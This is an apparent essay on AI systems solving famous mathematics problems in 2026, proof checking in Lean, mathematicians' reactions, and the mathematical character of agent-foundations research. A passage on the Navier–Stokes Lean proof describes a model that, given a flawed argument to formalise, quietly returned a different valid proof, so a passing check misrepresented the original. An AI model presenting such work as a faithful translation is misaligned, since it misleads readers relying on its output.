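The year's trend also suggests that the models' ability mattered. Hours of machine reasoning were already cheap in January, when GPT-5.2 and Gemini were solving minor Erdős problems, but famous problems were solved only as better models arrived. On Bloom's list, the share that DeepMind's systems solved rose from 0.6% to 2.5% between January and May, although the January search had presumably removed some of the easiest problems. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, and a version of Claude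 had succeeded by mid-November. If hours were all that mattered, people could have got these results by buying more hours of the January models. However, the companies' methods also improved, the later attempts may have used far more computing, and Alpöge steered the November attempt using a result that did not exist in August.

Two of the hardest results also took an enormous amount of work. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, OpenAI used 880,000 agent-hours on Navier–Stokes, or about 440 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. A person writing ten pages every working day would need about a century to produce Alpöge's 250,000 pages. No person, however able, could have found these proofs in the form the machines did. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, and people had started on shorter versions by 25 November. If it shrinks to a few hundred pages,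 an exceptional person could in principle have found it, which would make it more convincing that researcher ability was the limit. If it stays at many thousands of pages, the obstacle was probably the sheer volume of work.

Both results are also relevant to serial time. On Navier–Stokes, any serial work not already done in the existing literature had to fit into 88 hours. Either little of this work was left, or the machines did it far faster than people can.

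Human judgement still seems to have mattered for some results. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described the Riemann proof, in comments that Off the Kuff reprints, as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge was also involved in the Jacobian counterexample and the rival work on Navier–Stokes, which suggests he is unusually good at directing these systems. But he also had access to models that other mathematicians could not use, and OpenAI got most of its October results with a single prompt and no direction.

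None of these explanations covers every result. Neglect accounts for most of the minor Erdős problems, and breadth for the unit distance problem. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes needed something more, either greater ability, far more work or both. Together, the results count against a strong version of the view that problems stay open until somebody has built the theory they need. Existing theory was sufficient for the problems that the model solved in a few hours, but mathematicians had not managed to use it. The view fits the Riemann hypothesis better, where Alpöge's proof followed within six weeks of the result that prompted it.

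### The unsolved nine-tenths

In October the model produced no result on about 3,630 of its 4,000 problems. This makes it unlikely that most open problems are merely neglected. If most needed only a few hours of competent attention, a model that could prove a new theorem about the zeta function should have solved far more than a tenth of the 4,000.

Some of the unsolved problems may need more hours, as Navier–Stokes did. Others may be too hard for the model at any price, or may depend on theory that does not exist yet. The overall success rate is consistent with any of these explanations. If the model had the same 9.3% chance on every problem each time it tried, ten independent attempts would give results on 62% of them (1 − 0.907^10). Computing time would then be the limit, and money would remove it. If instead 9.3% of the problems were easy for the model and the rest impossible, ten attempts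 would give the same 372 results as one, and only a better model or new theory would help.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI could narrow it down. It measured how its models' success on the unit distance problem changed with the amount of computing, and it could do the same for the 4,000. Outsiders would also need a fixed list of problems that the companies had not chosen. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems intended partly as such a "denominator". Hours were the scarce input if old models given a hundred times the computing could solve most of what newer models solve, but ability was if their success levelled off early.

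## Checking and understanding proofs as the next limits

Once machines could produce proofs by the hundred, mathematicians had to find out which ones were correct and what they could learn from them. Terence Tao had expected this. In March 2026 he said that with AI, ideas took almost no effort to generate, so the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*).

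Checking proofs sometimes held mathematics back before AI. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, which is about how addition and multiplication are related. His proof ran to more than 500 pages and used so many new definitions that almost nobody could follow it. Years later, two mathematicians translated large parts of it into more familiar terms and pointed to what one called a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki replied that they had not understood his work, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023). Referees also spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres. They could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

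AI makes such cases more common, partly because readers can no longer treat poor writing as a quick sign of poor mathematics. Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer as well. Readers could presumably reject many bad proofs after a page or two. A language model's proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

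### What a Lean certificate covers

Nobody has to judge a machine-checked proof by appearances, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it. Reviewers also make sure that the author has not added axioms or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

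If a proof passes all this, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but it may not be the theorem that people wanted. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number greater than 1 for which every divisor is either 1 or the number itself. If the definition mistakenly has "some divisor" instead of "every divisor", all numbers greater than 1 count as prime, because 1 divides everything. Any even number greater than 2 is then the sum of two equal "primes", as 100 is the sum of 50 and 50. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the theorem follows from the definition as written.

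Most people would notice that mistake in a one-page file, but it would be easier to miss among hundreds of definitions that depend on one another. Lean's conventions can also mislead. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that involves subtraction may not mean what it seems to. A theorem's assumptions can even contradict each other, in which case it applies to nothing.

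The danger depends on how much a person has to read. The statement of October's theorem about the zeros of the zeta function is only nine lines long and uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. The Riemann hypothesis is also short to state, which is presumably why the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib could certify both the statement and the 17 million lines of proof within a day. A theorem about objects that nobody has formalised before is riskier, because someone has to write new definitions for it.

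### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

A certificate can also mislead readers about the accompanying paper, even when the formal statement is right. In September OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a conventional paper and in Lean. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That confidence is reasonable for the theorem but not for the paper's argument.

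Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the difference in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

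They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found similar mismatches. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an equation and its first m derivatives in terms of the input and its first m + 4 derivatives. The Lean version uses the first m + 5 derivatives of the input, so its result is weaker. Both arguments break functions down into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and add up their contributions. Each extra derivative of the input makes the contributions shrink faster by one power of |k|, the size of k, but solving the equation loses one power. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of about 1/|k|³, and five leave 1/|k|⁴. The number of pairs of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the sum of the 1/|k|³ terms behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. Four extra derivatives therefore seem to be enough, but the Lean code proves the bound only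 with five.

A second, deeper mismatch concerns a term involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound for this term by a different method, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

The way AI systems write such code makes mismatches between the code and the paper likely. The system drafts a Lean proof using the paper as a guide, runs the checker, and revises until the checker accepts the result. This process doesn't reward staying close to the paper, and if the paper contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

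Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The mismatch therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but it does matter to someone who wants to learn the method or reuse a lemma, because no program has checked the proof in the paper, which needs ordinary peer review.

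The study also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result covers all possible mathematical texts, including some whose meaning depends on the answer to an unsolvable problem, so it does not imply that translation will fail for any particular paper. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in under four minutes, although the researchers had told it which result worried them.

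### How much remains unchecked

Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley distinguishes between a result that someone has claimed, one that others have independently verified, and one that mathematicians have understood and absorbed. Bañuelos uses this distinction in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* to argue that most of the October release had so far only been claimed. Some of the year's best-known results had got much further than others.

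| Result | Verified? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | Yes, by outside mathematicians | Yes, and others soon extended it |
| Navier–Stokes | The theorem, in Lean, but not the paper's argument | Not fully by late October |
| October release | About 42% of problems have complete Lean certificates | A few results |
| Yang–Mills | No, five physicists have the 1,147 pages | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, in Lean | Not by the end of November |

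The 42% comes from Leech and colleagues and amounts to about 156 of the 372 problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the certified results were not quite settled. Leech and colleagues regard the fourteen early repairs as normal for new mathematics. The three withdrawals are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only the serious errors people had found in the first few days.

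GPT-6 Astra proved a conjecture on 27 September. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague then spent ten days understanding and rewriting the proof. OpenAI released its proof four hours before they posted their version, which Kogler considers much better. As a rough estimate, if each of the 372 problems took two people ten days, the remaining work would total 7,440 working days, or about thirty years for one person.

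Thirty years of work is not much for a profession with many thousands of members, but only a handful of specialists can read a given paper properly, and they get more credit for proving theorems than for checking somebody else's. Some proofs will also take far longer than ten days to check. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine has seen amateurs use his method with AI models to get results they do not understand. When they release such a proof, nobody has yet understood it.

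### Proof digestion

Tao uses the term *proof digestion* for reorganising and simplifying a correct proof and connecting it with the rest of mathematics. In his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July, he described a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, according to Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*. TagTeam (2026), a feed of blog posts, lists his digestion of the Jacobian counterexample on 21 July, two days after the counterexample was announced. On 6 August he published what he called a "partial" digestion of another counterexample.

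Counterexamples may be unusually easy to digest, because a reader can often check one directly. The Riemann proof is extremely hard to digest. Levent Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it at all. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they learned little about the primes from having it confirmed. They had hoped for new ideas, but Understanding AI reported that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained any.

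A proof is harder to digest when no author can explain it. Someone who publishes a theorem normally gives talks and answers questions about it. Tao noted that the people who release AI proofs often don't understand them well enough to do either. He considered it an advantage of the Riemann proof that people could at least consult Alpöge. AI proofs also usually come without a record of the failed attempts. OpenAI supplied its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs.

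People can learn a lot from failed attempts at a proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37, those numbers differ by 6, 12 and 18, and those differ by 6. He found that for nth powers the same procedure always ends in the constant 1 × 2 × … × n. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied the subject formally, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

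### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which more than 8,000 other people later signed. The medallists argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies had turned problem-solving into a competition. Their main claim is close to Thurston's view that mathematicians produce understanding.

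The signatories accept that AI can speed up research and do not reject its use. Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) summarises their concern that a rapid stream of true-or-false answers makes it harder to check results, notice new methods and connect them with earlier work. In October Tao went further, calling the blind pursuit of problem-solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

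Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems mainly in order to understand. He did not want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that standards for understanding and proof have changed before, for instance when mathematicians accepted proofs that relied on computers.

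Apart from the disagreement about values, it is unclear whether fast answers reduce understanding. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that they can, since people left the field after he solved its main problems. Some mathematicians are now more reluctant to share unfinished work, in case someone uses AI to solve the problem first. But mathematicians built on the unit distance proof within weeks, perhaps because it was short enough for experts to absorb quickly. A large number of long, badly explained proofs might reduce understanding instead.

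### Whether AI can do the checking and explaining

The difficulty of checking proofs may be temporary. Until recently, translating a long proof into Lean took experts years of tedious work, and AI systems did it badly. In May Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In early September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which a group of AI agents had written about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. By 9 November its researchers could do the same job in 30 hours.

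Other translations followed, according to Quanta Magazine. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that no person had fully understood and whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. On 10 November mathematicians learned that a formal proof had confirmed Harald Helfgott's theorem that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott had announced his proof in 2013, and it eventually filled more than 500 pages.

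Independent experts were satisfied with the translations by Anthropic and Axiom. If the work stays this fast and reliable, few long proofs will have to wait years to be checked. A person will still need to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually far shorter than the proof, and AI systems can help look for mistakes in them. Matching the code to the written argument takes more work. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

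A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Hundreds of papers had explored what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and a certified proof turns those conditional results into theorems. Four other papers in the October release already relied on the release's theorem about the zeta function. Mathematicians had cited the classification of finite simple groups for decades, though none of them understood the whole proof.

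There is less evidence that AI can explain proofs well. Even with help from one of the best models available, Alpöge could not produce a readable account of the Riemann proof. In July, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, discussed why good writing needs a theory of mind that AI still lacked. AI's ability to explain proofs could improve quickly, as its ability to translate them into Lean did. But even a perfect explanation takes time to read, and the people best placed to use it have other papers to read. If the output of mathematics is human understanding, readers' attention will probably become the limit on progress. But if it is theorems, AI systems that can use one another's results need not wait for human readers.

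### Choosing problems and building theories

Most of 2026's successes answered questions that people had already asked. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking and which concepts to define. Tao worries that AI is using up the good open problems like a non-renewable resource. In a passage that Willison (2026) reprints, he adds that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem before the project has reached its potential. The October release left about nine-tenths of its 4,000 problems unsolved, so there is no general shortage yet, but that count doesn't show how many of the remaining problems are fruitful, which is Tao's concern.

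The roles of Taniyama and Frey in the history of Fermat's Last Theorem suggest that good judgement about problems may be a different ability from proving theorems. Similarly, Alpöge says he chose the setting himself in the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Feedback on definitions is also much slower than feedback on proofs. Lean can check a proof within hours or days, which gives AI developers something to train on, but a definition is neither true nor false, and its value depends on what people later do with it. Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, for example, twenty years before Perelman used it to prove the Poincaré conjecture. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives a similar example from astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred model. Patel thinks the better theory survived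 because of judgement that nobody can spell out, let alone turn into a training signal. Beauty is not a reliable guide either. Kepler wrongly believed that the five Platonic solids fitted between the orbits of the six known planets, a theory he found beautiful.

But the two abilities overlap. Anyone trying to prove a hard theorem has to choose intermediate goals and define new objects, and most choices lead nowhere. Claude made a choice of this kind when it suggested how long a chain of transformations the Riemann proof needed. Experts can also misjudge goals. The number theorist Frank Calegari described October's theorem about the zeta function as an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

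Choosing problems well is therefore probably part of the same ability, but both people and machines learn it more slowly because they wait longer to find out whether they were right. The Riemann proof should provide some evidence once mathematicians have digested it. If it contains new concepts that they can use elsewhere, a system that became good at proving theorems will also have helped to build theory. If it is mainly a very long combination of known methods, theory building will look more like a separate limit.

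## Agent foundations: mathematical work whose definitions are unsettled

Most of the work in agent foundations is theory building, so the field looks like the part of alignment research that is closest to pure mathematics and would benefit most from more able researchers. However, researchers who want to understand agents often don't have an exact statement to prove, as number theorists working on the Riemann hypothesis do.

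### Altair's account of the field

Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) explains how his field differs from both. He says that scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed and then test its predictions, while mathematicians don't need their axioms or theorems to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical.

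He thinks this can work because agency, like computation, does not depend on what a system is made of. You can do the same sum on silicon chips or an abacus, so a theory of computation need not mention either. The field lacks *formal definitions*, which are mathematical objects chosen to stand for informal ideas such as "agent". Researchers are still working out which objects are right.

Altair spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to state and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed an experiment next. When people ask which experiments he plans, he feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered together a prototype. The agents that worry him do not exist yet, and he expects them to be fatally dangerous by default, so what he could learn from building one would not justify the risk. He thinks existing AI models don't display what he is trying to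 understand.

Altair also thinks researchers already have the facts they need. They know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, and want to work out what follows. For example, they would like to know what fraction of AI systems would show *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. He compares such questions to an open conjecture whose truth the axioms already determine. He says chemistry is different because everyday observation leaves open far too many theories of matter.

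Some readers took this to mean that his work has no connection to reality. Altair replied that by "experiments" he meant the kind of thing people do with PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one. After more than three years of work, he wrote that he didn't have one yet.

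If Altair is right, agent foundations is like mathematics in that experiments contribute almost nothing and progress is limited by thinking. But work in agent foundations is harder to check than mathematics, because a researcher could spend years proving correct theorems about a poor definition of an agent.

### The comparison with Turing

Altair's main example of such work succeeding is the theory of computation. Archimedes could hardly have discovered it, because nothing in his experience would have suggested a computing machine. But Altair thinks that people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, could have discovered it without inventing the transistor. He adds that people invented fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum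 computers. He doubts that Alan Turing used an experiment to resolve any problem while writing his 1936 paper.

Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters questioned this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his theory to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"), a question in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. Altair admitted that he was not very confident of his version. The paper's title, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supports the commenters.

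Turing had a precise question to answer, because Hilbert had asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement in formal logic was provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing had to define "procedure". He defined it as a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules.

With a definition like this, a short argument can rule out whole classes of procedures. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if the program would stop, and stops otherwise. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist. Turing used an argument of this kind to show that Hilbert's procedure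 cannot exist either.

This history supports Altair's claim that experiments were unnecessary, but Turing had good signs that his definition was the right one. It settled a question that mathematicians had already posed, and it agreed with a very different-looking definition that Alonzo Church published the same year, since anything computable under one is computable under the other. No general definition of "agent" has comparable support so far.

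Turing also had good examples to study. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did sums by following rules, and Turing justified his machine by analysing what such a person does on paper. As Altair says, researchers have similarly wide experience of agents. But clerks who follow rules all do much the same kind of thing, and it is less obvious what a person, an ant colony and an AI system have in common.

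Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, at first doubted that armchair work could be enough, but the example of computation persuaded him that it might be. He regards it as an open question whether a theory of agents will resemble the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. In complex systems, surprising observations can guide theory. His example is Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists measured this long before the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the way networks such as blood vessels supply the body.

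### Logical induction: the criterion

The best-known result in agent foundations started from a gap in probability theory. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might sensibly give a 10% probability to the claim that it is a 7, but the standard rules forbid this. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every provable statement does, and a statement cannot be less probable than one that implies it. The rules therefore require a probability of 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They can't account for the good evidence mathematicians have for the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven.

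Philosophers and statisticians have known of this problem since at least 1950. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle was uncertainty about what would count as a solution. They collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner, such as being well calibrated and giving equal probability to each possible value of a late digit of π, then looked for a single criterion that would imply many of them.

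The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to a price of 10 cents. Each day the reasoner posts its prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader has a rule for each day that determines how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader is efficient if a computer can produce the rule for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

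Nobody knows what most shares are worth until the theorem prover reaches their sentences, so the criterion considers every assignment of "true" and "false" that is still consistent with the list. Let V(n, W) be the trader's total gain or loss by day n if W is the correct assignment. The trader exploits the market if V(n, W), over all days and all assignments still possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that it risks only a fixed sum for unlimited possible winnings. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

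Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation are both 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be certain to get a dollar, without knowing what the sentence means. If the prices stayed there, the trader could do this every day and gain without limit, so a logical inductor has to correct them eventually. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader who never held more than one share could earn 20 cents per swing, so the price of every sentence must converge.

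*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, explains that prices must come to reflect any pattern in logic that can be spotted efficiently, because otherwise some trader could profit from it. If no efficient method can predict late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### Logical induction: the proof

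The criterion would be useless if nothing could satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can, by building one from three parts.

One part, MarketMaker, takes a trader's rule for the day and finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing. It uses an adjustment that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the trader would still buy a sentence at those prices, its price must already be $1, and the trader cannot profit because the sentence is worth at most $1. If the trader would still sell, the price must be $0, so the trader cannot profit from selling either.

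For example, suppose that at price p a trader buys 0.6 − p shares of a sentence, or sells if this number is negative. The adjusted price is p + (0.6 − p), or 0.6, so MarketMaker sets the price at 60 cents and the trader does nothing. In general, MarketMaker finds the fixed point only approximately, but well enough that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These limits of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on never add up to more than a dollar.

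This defeats one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many. The second part, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a set budget. The third part, TradingFirm, lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one trader. It weights trader k with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b), and on day n it uses only the first n traders. Together they can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b.

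The algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm every day. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the prices. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and could lose at most $2 on the other traders, so it would exploit the prices too. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices, and the algorithm meets the criterion.

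The proof works only if a trader's orders change continuously with prices. This requirement also resolves a paradox raised by self-referential sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy this sentence whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. If their orders change continuously, a stable price always exists.

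Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of the seventeen properties, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. This is the best evidence that the definition is good. No algorithm could have all seventeen, because a few of them conflict. Will Sawin, who later strengthened the unit distance result, showed this with Abram Demski in 2013. One of the conflicting properties is that a reasoner should become certain that a statement holds for all numbers as it sees it hold for each number in turn.

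The algorithm is too slow to be practical. MarketMaker tries possible sets of prices one after another and tests each set against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences being traded. For 100 sentences there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

Nobody can calculate in general how long a logical inductor takes to reach sensible prices, even with a faster computer. Suppose someone could calculate, for any sentence, the deadlines by which its price must have risen permanently above 90 cents, 99 cents and so on if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. One could then decide whether any sentence was provable by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, but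 no algorithm can decide this for every sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's method cannot run on any computer, but methods that combine many predictors in a similar way work well in practice. The researchers hoped that logical induction would also inspire useful methods, but left this as an empirical question. Even in the field's clearest success, they proved that the algorithm meets the criterion but would need experiments to find out whether the idea helps anyone build a better system.

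### What if a false theorem were true?

Before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a number theorist could say that if it were false, there would be an elliptic curve that was not modular. Now that the theorem is proved, ordinary logic is much less helpful, because supposing the theorem false contradicts a known truth, and anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a statement A is both true and false. Since A is true, "A or 1 = 2" is also true. But A is false, so 1 = 2 must be true.

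The number theorist's answer still seems better, but it is hard to define why. Ribet proved that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would yield a non-modular curve, and Wiles proved that no such curve exists. Anyone who imagines a counterexample has to give up one of these theorems, or something more basic such as a rule of arithmetic. Most people would give up Wiles's theorem, perhaps because it came last, but that is not a mathematical reason to keep Ribet's instead. Alignment researchers call these suppositions *logical counterfactuals*, and a definition of them would have to specify which truths to keep.

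Philosophers have written about the problem since at least 1990. It matters to agent foundations because a computer program that chooses between actions seems to need such suppositions. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10, and its code determines that it will take $10. In ordinary logic, "if the program takes $5, it receives a million dollars" and "if the program takes $5, it receives nothing" are then both true, because the program does not take $5. The program needs a way to identify "if it takes $5, it receives $5" as the right description of the option it rejects.

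Logical induction gives sensible probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or refuted, but it may not help with reasoning from a statement already known to be false. The usual way to calculate the probability of B supposing A is to divide the probability that both are true by the probability of A. If "Fermat's Last Theorem is false" has a probability of 10%, and "Fermat's Last Theorem is false and a non-modular curve exists" has a probability of 9.5%, then the probability that a non-modular curve exists, supposing the theorem is false, is a reasonable 95%. But once the algorithm receives Wiles's proof, both probabilities shrink towards zero, and nothing guarantees that their ratio remains sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the answers from before the proof arrives to be reasonable, especially if it takes a long time to arrive, but they could not prove this and left the problem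 open.

| Informal idea | Formal definition | What researchers then proved |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanical procedure | Turing's machine, 1936 | No procedure can decide whether every program stops |
| Good reasoning about unproved statements | The logical induction criterion, 2016 | A computable algorithm meets it |
| "What if this false theorem were true?" | None agreed | Nothing yet |
| An agent in general | None agreed | Results about special cases only |

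A stronger prover, human or machine, would be of little direct use in the last two rows, because nobody can yet state what it should prove. It could still help researchers discard bad definitions sooner by working out the consequences of each one proposed.

### The critics' case

The longest reply to *Agent foundations* came from an anonymous commenter who does not work on AI safety. The commenter thinks mathematical elegance is a poor guide to usefulness. People remember the abstract mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and never hear about the far larger amount that didn't. For every model that captures a complicated system, many similar-looking ones fail, and a researcher can tell which kind they have only from evidence.

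The commenter also thinks computation may formalise unusually well. People have intuitions about many other things, such as consciousness, but have not found formal definitions that everyone accepts. Anyone who compares agency with computation is assuming that agency is also easy to formalise.

The reply quotes an older exchange on the same question. One side imagined two groups of early astronomers. One group insisted that planets must follow a simple rule and guessed that they moved in circles, while the other thought nature was too messy for exact rules. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors discovered the real laws. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that planetary motion is relatively easy to formalise and that astronomers could only observe, whereas people who study what makes us happy or what makes companies succeed can make progress by trying things out.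 In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo said that he had since changed his position dramatically and now thinks we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The objection that the theories remain untested is harder to answer. Researchers can already study agents by looking at humans and inexpensive AI models. If a theory of agents can't explain anything about either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about more powerful systems. The commenter quotes Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that contains the goal. Theorems about tidy agents might not apply to such minds. How closely real systems resemble agents is a factual question, and the commenter thinks it may be the most important one.

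Altair answered that he wants to understand agency in general, not just idealised superintelligence, and that he expects his theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with his essay's claim, made in August 2025, that existing models don't display the phenomenon he studies. That claim has also become less plausible. Thirteen months later, ten thousand copies of an OpenAI model worked together for days on the Navier–Stokes problem. Such a system is surely closer to an agent than the chatbots of 2025, and researchers can study it.

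One commenter, Cole Wyeth, gave an example of a theoretical idea that had already led to a prediction. In Solomonoff's theory, an ideal predictor gives more probability to sequences that short computer programs can generate. Wyeth had predicted that language models would imitate this ideal reasonably well without special training, and he says they apparently do, though he calls the evidence very loose.

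### Thought experiments

A commenter called aysja defended armchair work by pointing to its record in science, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. Suppose that lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and someone on the platform, halfway between the two strikes, sees both flashes at once. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the flash at the front and away from the one at the back, so sees the front flash first. If light travels at the same speed for both observers, as Einstein assumed, the passenger has to conclude that the lightning struck the front first. Einstein could therefore work out, without building anything, that simultaneity depends on the observer. Another of aysja's examples is Erwin Schrödinger, who predicted that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose structure does not simply repeat, about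 a decade before biologists discovered the structure of DNA.

Aysja accepts that most armchair theories come to nothing, but says that most experiments do too. Aysja argues that both should be judged by the value of their successes, and that armchair theories account for a large share of scientific progress.

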